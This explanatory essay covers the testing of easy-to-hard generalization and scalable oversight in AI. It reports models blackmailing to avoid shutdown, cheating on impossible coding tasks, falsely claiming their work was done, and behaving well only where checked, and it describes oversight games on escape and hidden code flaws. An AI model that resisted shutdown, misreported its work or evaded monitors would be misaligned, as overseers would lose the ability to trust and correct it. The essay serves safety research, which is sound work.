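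A more modest use of activations is to detect when something unusual is happening. Mallen and colleagues trained a detector on the normal pattern of probe scores across layers, using only Alice's easy problems. It then distinguished Bob's hard problems from Alice's hard problems with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Developers could build such a detector without labels for hard problems, but they would have to decide how unusual a pattern must be to raise an alarm. Hard problems that a model answers truthfully also differ from easy ones, so a sensitive detector could flag nearly all the target problems. Developers could choose the threshold using hard problems with known answers, but an alarm on a target problem might still mean only that the problem is harder than any of those.

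## What must be assumed to go beyond human-checkable tests

Researchers can find out whether a probe tracks the truth only on problems with known answers, and much the same goes for the other evidence about easy-to-hard methods. To conclude that a method also works on target problems, they need an argument like this one:

1. The method worked on every difficulty tier that people could check.
2. The target problems differ from those tiers only in degree.
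3. So the method works on the target problems.

Experiments can establish the first statement for a particular method and task. The second is a *bridging assumption*, a premise needed to draw conclusions about uncheckable problems from results on checkable ones.

Even if that assumption is true, it may not be enough. Chess puzzles rated 2000 differ only in degree from puzzles rated 1500, yet training on easy puzzles often helped Burns and colleagues' models on puzzles rated 1500 but not on those rated 2000. We must therefore make the stronger assumption that the target problems are close enough to the checkable ones for the method to keep working.

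### The circularity

Testing that premise directly would require scoring the method on problems nobody can score. Experts, chess engines and proof checkers can all provide trustworthy labels for more problems, but a problem with a trustworthy label is no longer a target problem.

Bowkis and colleagues describe an especially severe form of this difficulty, in which the uncheckable task is a judgment about safety. In the plan they examine, AI agents do the research needed to decide whether a more capable AI system is safe. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then rely on it to design experiments that reveal whether a new model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests, and a high score is no evidence that the experiments it designs will work. To check those experiments,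 the developers would already need to know which models are honest.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate methods on tasks people cannot yet check. Researchers could come to understand generalization well enough to predict it, or they could get better at evaluating the hard task itself. They would still have to test a theory of generalization on checkable tasks, but a theory that correctly predicted surprising failures there would deserve more trust than a curve fitted to past accuracies. To improve evaluation, people could break a judgment into smaller ones. This helps only if the smaller judgments are easier, and some may stay hard, such as judging how much an experiment on one model can teach researchers about another.

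As with calibration, collecting more unlabeled problems is not enough to establish a model's accuracy on them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that researchers can't determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on new problems without assuming something about how those problems differ from old ones. The assumptions must be strong enough to determine how likely each answer is to be correct, which is as hard as finding the best possible model.

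Suppose a reward model approves tidy solutions and rejects untidy ones. On easy problems, half the solutions are tidy. Of the tidy ones 90% are correct, and of the untidy ones 30% are, so the reward model is right 80% of the time. On the target problems, only a quarter of the solutions are tidy. Two assumptions both fit these facts:

- Tidy solutions are still correct 90% of the time and untidy ones 30%. The reward model's accuracy is then 75%.
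- Correct solutions are still tidy as often as before (75% of the time), and so are wrong ones (12.5%). Its accuracy is then 85%.

The reward model has got worse under one assumption and better under the other. A million more unlabeled solutions would give a more precise estimate of the share that are tidy, but wouldn't show which assumption is right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about a related problem and adds that guarantees without labels are possible once an assumption links the two settings.

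Such assumptions can work well in practice. Garg and colleagues' method uses labeled data to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. It then estimates accuracy on new, unlabeled data as the share of answers above the same threshold. Across several kinds of change, such as blurred images and new subgroups, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues needed labels for the new data to discover this, and their theorem implies that the method must fail for some other kinds of change.

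### Bounds that need no assumptions

It is possible to say something about accuracy without any bridging assumption. Suppose people can check 60% of the problems in a collection, and a model solves 90% of those. It has then solved 54% of the whole collection. It may have solved all of the other 40% or none of them, so its overall accuracy lies between 54% and 94%. If c is the share of problems people can check and a is the accuracy on them,

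$$ca \;\le\; \text{overall accuracy} \;\le\; ca+(1-c)$$

Economists use bounds like this for surveys in which some people don't answer. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes. A larger sample does not narrow the range, because the same share is still missing. For the uncheckable problems alone, the range is 0% to 100%.

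Assumptions about the uncheckable 40% narrow the range:

| Assumed accuracy on the uncheckable problems | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anything | 54% to 94% |
| No higher than on the checkable problems | 54% to 90% |
| No higher, but at least half as high | 72% to 90% |
| The same | 90% |

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. If nobody can defend the assumption behind the last row, reporting only that row is what Manski calls "wishful extrapolation". The middle rows are often more useful, because people who disagree about the exact accuracy may still agree on a range.

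Asking an AI system to choose the assumption might not help. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that systems built on current machine learning will do no better than people at finding credible assumptions about missing data. Newer systems may do better, but people would still need a reason to trust a system's choice, and they could score its earlier choices only where the missing data later became available.

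One reply is that all reasoning from experience needs premises like these. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1955 that past observations of green objects fit both the prediction that they will stay green and the prediction that they will turn blue. Nobody takes the second prediction seriously. Manski suggests this is because someone who knows what color is physically, and assumes that objects' physical properties are stable, has good reason to prefer the first.

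Any argument for trusting a method beyond human-checkable tests needs assumptions, but not all of them are as credible as the assumption that colors stay stable. Easy-to-hard methods rely on at least five that each need separate justification: that accuracy does not drop abruptly at the limit of what humans can check, that checkable problems are representative of uncheckable ones, that the model has not learned to predict the labeler's answers instead of the correct ones, that it behaves the same whether or not anyone can check its work, and that its errors do not grow under optimization.

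### A break at the human limit

The main reason to expect no sudden drop in a model's accuracy at the limit of human ability is that this limit depends on things like human memory, the length of a career and how long a field has existed. A problem just beyond the best expert need not differ from one the expert can barely solve in any way that affects a model's accuracy.

However, the limit does affect the training data, because human labels and most human writing stop there. Burns and colleagues call this a *disanalogy*, a way in which their experiments differ from the situation they are meant to represent. Their models may have seen similar answers in pretraining, but no text demonstrates superhuman abilities. They suspect that these leaked answers help a model more when researchers only prompt it than when they train it on the task.

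Researchers can set an artificial ceiling below the real limit of what humans can check, then vary it. With physics questions, for example, they could train a model only on questions that laypeople answer reliably, then test it on questions just below and just above that ceiling. They would then repeat the experiment with the ceiling at the level of students, and again at the level of experts. To test above the expert ceiling, they would need questions that only the very best specialists can answer. At each ceiling, they would also train a second copy of the model on labels from both sides, so that they don't mistake an ordinary increase in difficulty for an effect of the ceiling.

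Suppose the two copies score the same below each ceiling, but above it the copy without the higher labels scores 2 points lower, whether the ceiling is a layperson, a student or an expert. Crossing a ceiling then seems to matter little. If the difference instead grows from 2 points with the layperson to 6 with the student and 15 with the expert, there is less reason to expect a small effect at the real limit.

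Three ceilings are only three data points, however. A standard rule for small samples, which adds one to the successes and two to the trials, turns three successes out of three into an 80% chance of success at the next ceiling. That figure also assumes that the real limit is like the artificial ones, but they differ somewhat because expert answers to questions above the layperson's ceiling are widely available online. A stricter test would pretrain a model on text with the advanced material removed. This would be expensive, and some of the material would probably remain, but it would address the difference directly.

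### Whether checkable problems are representative

The last row of the table of bounds assumes that a model does as well on uncheckable problems as on checkable ones. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*. Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments, and checkable problems are not a random sample of all problems. They are more likely to have clear criteria and to resemble work that people have done before.

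Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' skill at writing, a task without clear answers, is little evidence that training on tasks with clear answers carries over to tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong. In their view, people can judge writing well enough to train models on it, so that feedback explains the skill better than carry-over does.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Ansh questions whether problems people can't check are harder than those they can. Designing secure cryptography may be as difficult as making advanced AI safe, but people can evaluate it better because they have worked on it for longer. Developers could then train a model on difficult subjects that people can check and hope its abilities transfer to a different subject of similar difficulty. Ansh expects this to be easier than transfer from easy problems to hard ones, but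 thinks developers will eventually need both.

This is a reasonable way to shorten one part of the extrapolation. It replaces the assumption that a method works on harder problems with the assumption that it works on different problems of the same difficulty, which may not hold.

Researchers can partly test whether checkable problems are representative of uncheckable ones by sorting the checkable problems by how much work it took to check them. If a model is right on 95% of problems that take a minute to check, 90% of those that take an hour and 80% of those that take a week, it would be rash to assume 90% accuracy on problems that nobody can check. The assumption would be more credible if accuracy stayed the same as checking took longer. Researchers can also test the model on questions answered by research completed after its training data ends, since nobody could check those answers until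 recently.

### Training on cases like the test

A representative test can stop being representative if developers train on similar problems. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example from Anthropic. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three such tests.

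| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of good behavior in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| About the same amount, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the latter kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last two datasets do equally well on these tests. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests did not, however, reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. The advice data produced the best overall result on an older version of those audits, although it used 28 times less text and involved no dilemmas for the AI system itself. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in the test can make misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

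The same problem appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

The result is encouraging as well as worrying, because the advice data carried over to a different kind of situation. Explaining the reasons seems to have mattered. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

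These experiments tested one subject against another, not easy problems against hard ones. They also needed audits that people could trust. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the audits cover a limited set of failures and can't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere, so the advice data might have gaps of its own that the audits don't cover.

### Predicting the labeler

A probe or a model trained on easy labels may have learned to predict what a careful person would write, which can differ from the truth on the hard target problems. Relying on an easy-to-hard method means assuming that this has not happened.

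Burns and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether strong models copy their weak supervisors' mistakes. A model that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Their strong models agreed more often than that, so they had copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. But larger models agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did, even though larger models should be better able to memorize its labels.

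That trend may not continue with human supervisors, and Burns and colleagues list this as another disanalogy. A future model may find human mistakes very easy to imitate because language models train on an enormous amount of human writing, whereas the large models in their experiments had never trained on predicting what small models say. Results from weak-to-strong experiments could therefore be too optimistic.

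Researchers could make the experiment more realistic by training the strong model on a large amount of the weak supervisor's output, until it can accurately predict the supervisor's mistakes, before running the usual weak-to-strong training. If the strong model still recovered about the same share of the performance gap, imitation would be less of a concern. For an easy-to-hard method, researchers could run the same test with a supervisor that labels easy problems correctly and makes known mistakes on hard ones. The strong model's answers to the hard problems would show whether it gives the correct answer or the one the supervisor would probably give.

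### Behaving alike when nobody can check

A model might also recognize which problems people can check. Ansh suggests testing methods on checkable subjects that closely resemble the target subjects, using the same AI systems that developers plan to deploy. But Ansh warns that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could probably tell the test subjects from the target subjects. It could then behave well on the test subjects and misbehave on the target ones.

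The assumption that models behave alike in both cases has some support. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. But models can behave differently without scheming. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude.

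Problems beyond a model's ability can also change its behavior. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completion in 29%. Researchers could detect this only because they knew the tasks were impossible. A model may also be unable to solve a target problem, but nobody would know that a convincing answer had to be false.

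To look for such differences, researchers can disguise checkable problems as uncheckable ones. For example, they could present an unpublished result as an open question, tell the model that nobody knows the answer, and secretly grade its response. If accuracy or honesty drops compared with openly graded problems, the assumption is false for that model. If neither drops, the model may behave the same way on both kinds of problem, or it may have realized that the disguised problems were checkable.

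Ansh describes a harsher test, in which one team builds models to defeat an oversight method and another has to make the method work anyway. The test may be too strict for methods that rely on a model's internal activations, because the first team could reshape those activations in ways that real scheming models could not.

### Errors under optimization

Training against human judgment removes the errors people notice. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect the remaining errors to be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

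Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in a large body of work. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 74 errors and miss 26. After more training, the model makes 10 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones. Reviewers now find 12 and miss 28. Total errors fall from 100 to 40, and the errors reviewers find fall by more than 80%, but the number they miss rises slightly.

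An easy-to-hard method has some protection against error because its labels come from problems that people judge well. This protection weakens when developers use a reward model trained on those labels to train another model on hard problems, as Sun and colleagues did in mathematics. The second model may then find answers that the reward model scores too highly. Going beyond human-checkable tests therefore requires assuming that such errors don't grow as this training continues.

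This assumption is one of the easier ones to test on stand-ins. Researchers can train a model for longer and longer against a reward model that learned only from easy problems, then compare the reward it earns on hard problems with its accuracy against withheld expert labels. The method is working as long as both rise together. Optimization starts to do harm at the point where accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising. That point may come sooner on target problems, where a wrong answer is easier to disguise.

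### Going up in small steps

Developers could move beyond human ability in many small steps rather than one large jump. A model they trust would supervise a slightly more capable model, which would supervise the next, and so on. Kordi and colleagues' results offer some support for this, because training helped most on neighboring tiers.

Burns and colleagues placed two models of intermediate size between a weak supervisor and the strongest model. On chess puzzles, this recovered more of the performance gap than having the weak supervisor train the student directly, especially for the largest models. In early experiments, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on comparisons of chatbot responses. The researchers suspect that intermediate models help only where a large difference between supervisor and student hurts performance, as it did in chess.

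People can check each step only up to the limit of their own ability. Beyond that limit, each check depends on a model whose reliability they have inferred from the previous step, so errors can accumulate as they do in a long solution. Making the steps smaller raises the chance that each one succeeds but requires more of them.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this trade-off. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model trying to evade it, and rate both players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the stronger model's rating in the game is D points higher, then

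$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

All the steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. The table applies the formula to models whose general abilities are 800 points apart, assuming that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. In one column, an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched, while in the other the overseer has a 400-point advantage because overseeing is easier than evading.

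| Number of steps | Evenly matched | Overseer has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

Small steps help a good deal when overseeing is the easier job, until there are too many. When the overseer and the system it oversees are evenly matched, extra steps only make things worse.

Engels and colleagues measured how skill rises with general ability in four games between language models, then calculated the chance of success with the best number of steps. With a 400-point difference in general ability, the results were as follows:

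- **Debate**, where a judge decides which of two debaters is right: 51.7%, against 50% for a judge who guesses.
- **Mafia**, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer: 13.5%.
- **Backdoor Code**, where the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program: 10.0%.
- **Wargames**, a role-playing exercise in which an AI system tries to escape: 9.4%.

The chances generally fell as the difference in ability grew. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so the best number of steps rose with the difference. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more, and the best number of steps fell from two for moderate differences to one for large ones.

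These percentages are not forecasts for easy-to-hard methods. The opponents had instructions to defeat the overseer, and a model without hidden goals might be much easier to supervise. The games were simple, and the calculation treats the steps as independent, although a fault in one step could make later ones more or less likely to fail. It also assumes that the fitted trends continue for stronger models, which is itself a bridging assumption. Still, the study is good evidence that small steps are not automatically safe. Developers would need to show that, at equal ability, checking is easier than producing a convincing error, and that this remains true at higher levels of ability.

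### Silent failure

If a bridging assumption is false, developers may not find out. Canavan and colleagues call this *silent failure*. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody has labels for such cases, so the method could perform well on standard tests and miss the real violations until one caused a disaster.

In the collection where people can check 60% of the problems, developers see the same 90% score whether the model gets all the uncheckable problems right or all of them wrong. Even when it gets them all wrong, the model can sound just as confident, give consistent answers and agree with other models that share its mistakes.

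Bowkis and colleagues contrast silent failure with a case in which researchers know they have failed to find a way to make the next AI system safe. Its developers can then delay the release or try something else. After a silent failure, they have a convincing safety assessment and see no reason to wait. Most sciences correct such mistakes through later experiments, but here the correction may come only after the system is released.

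Canavan and colleagues recommend evaluating methods on data with the difficulties expected in real use, such as distracting features and questions without definite answers, so that developers can see some failures while they still have labels. They caution that their own tests may miss other failures, because real tasks may contain difficulties that nobody thought to include.
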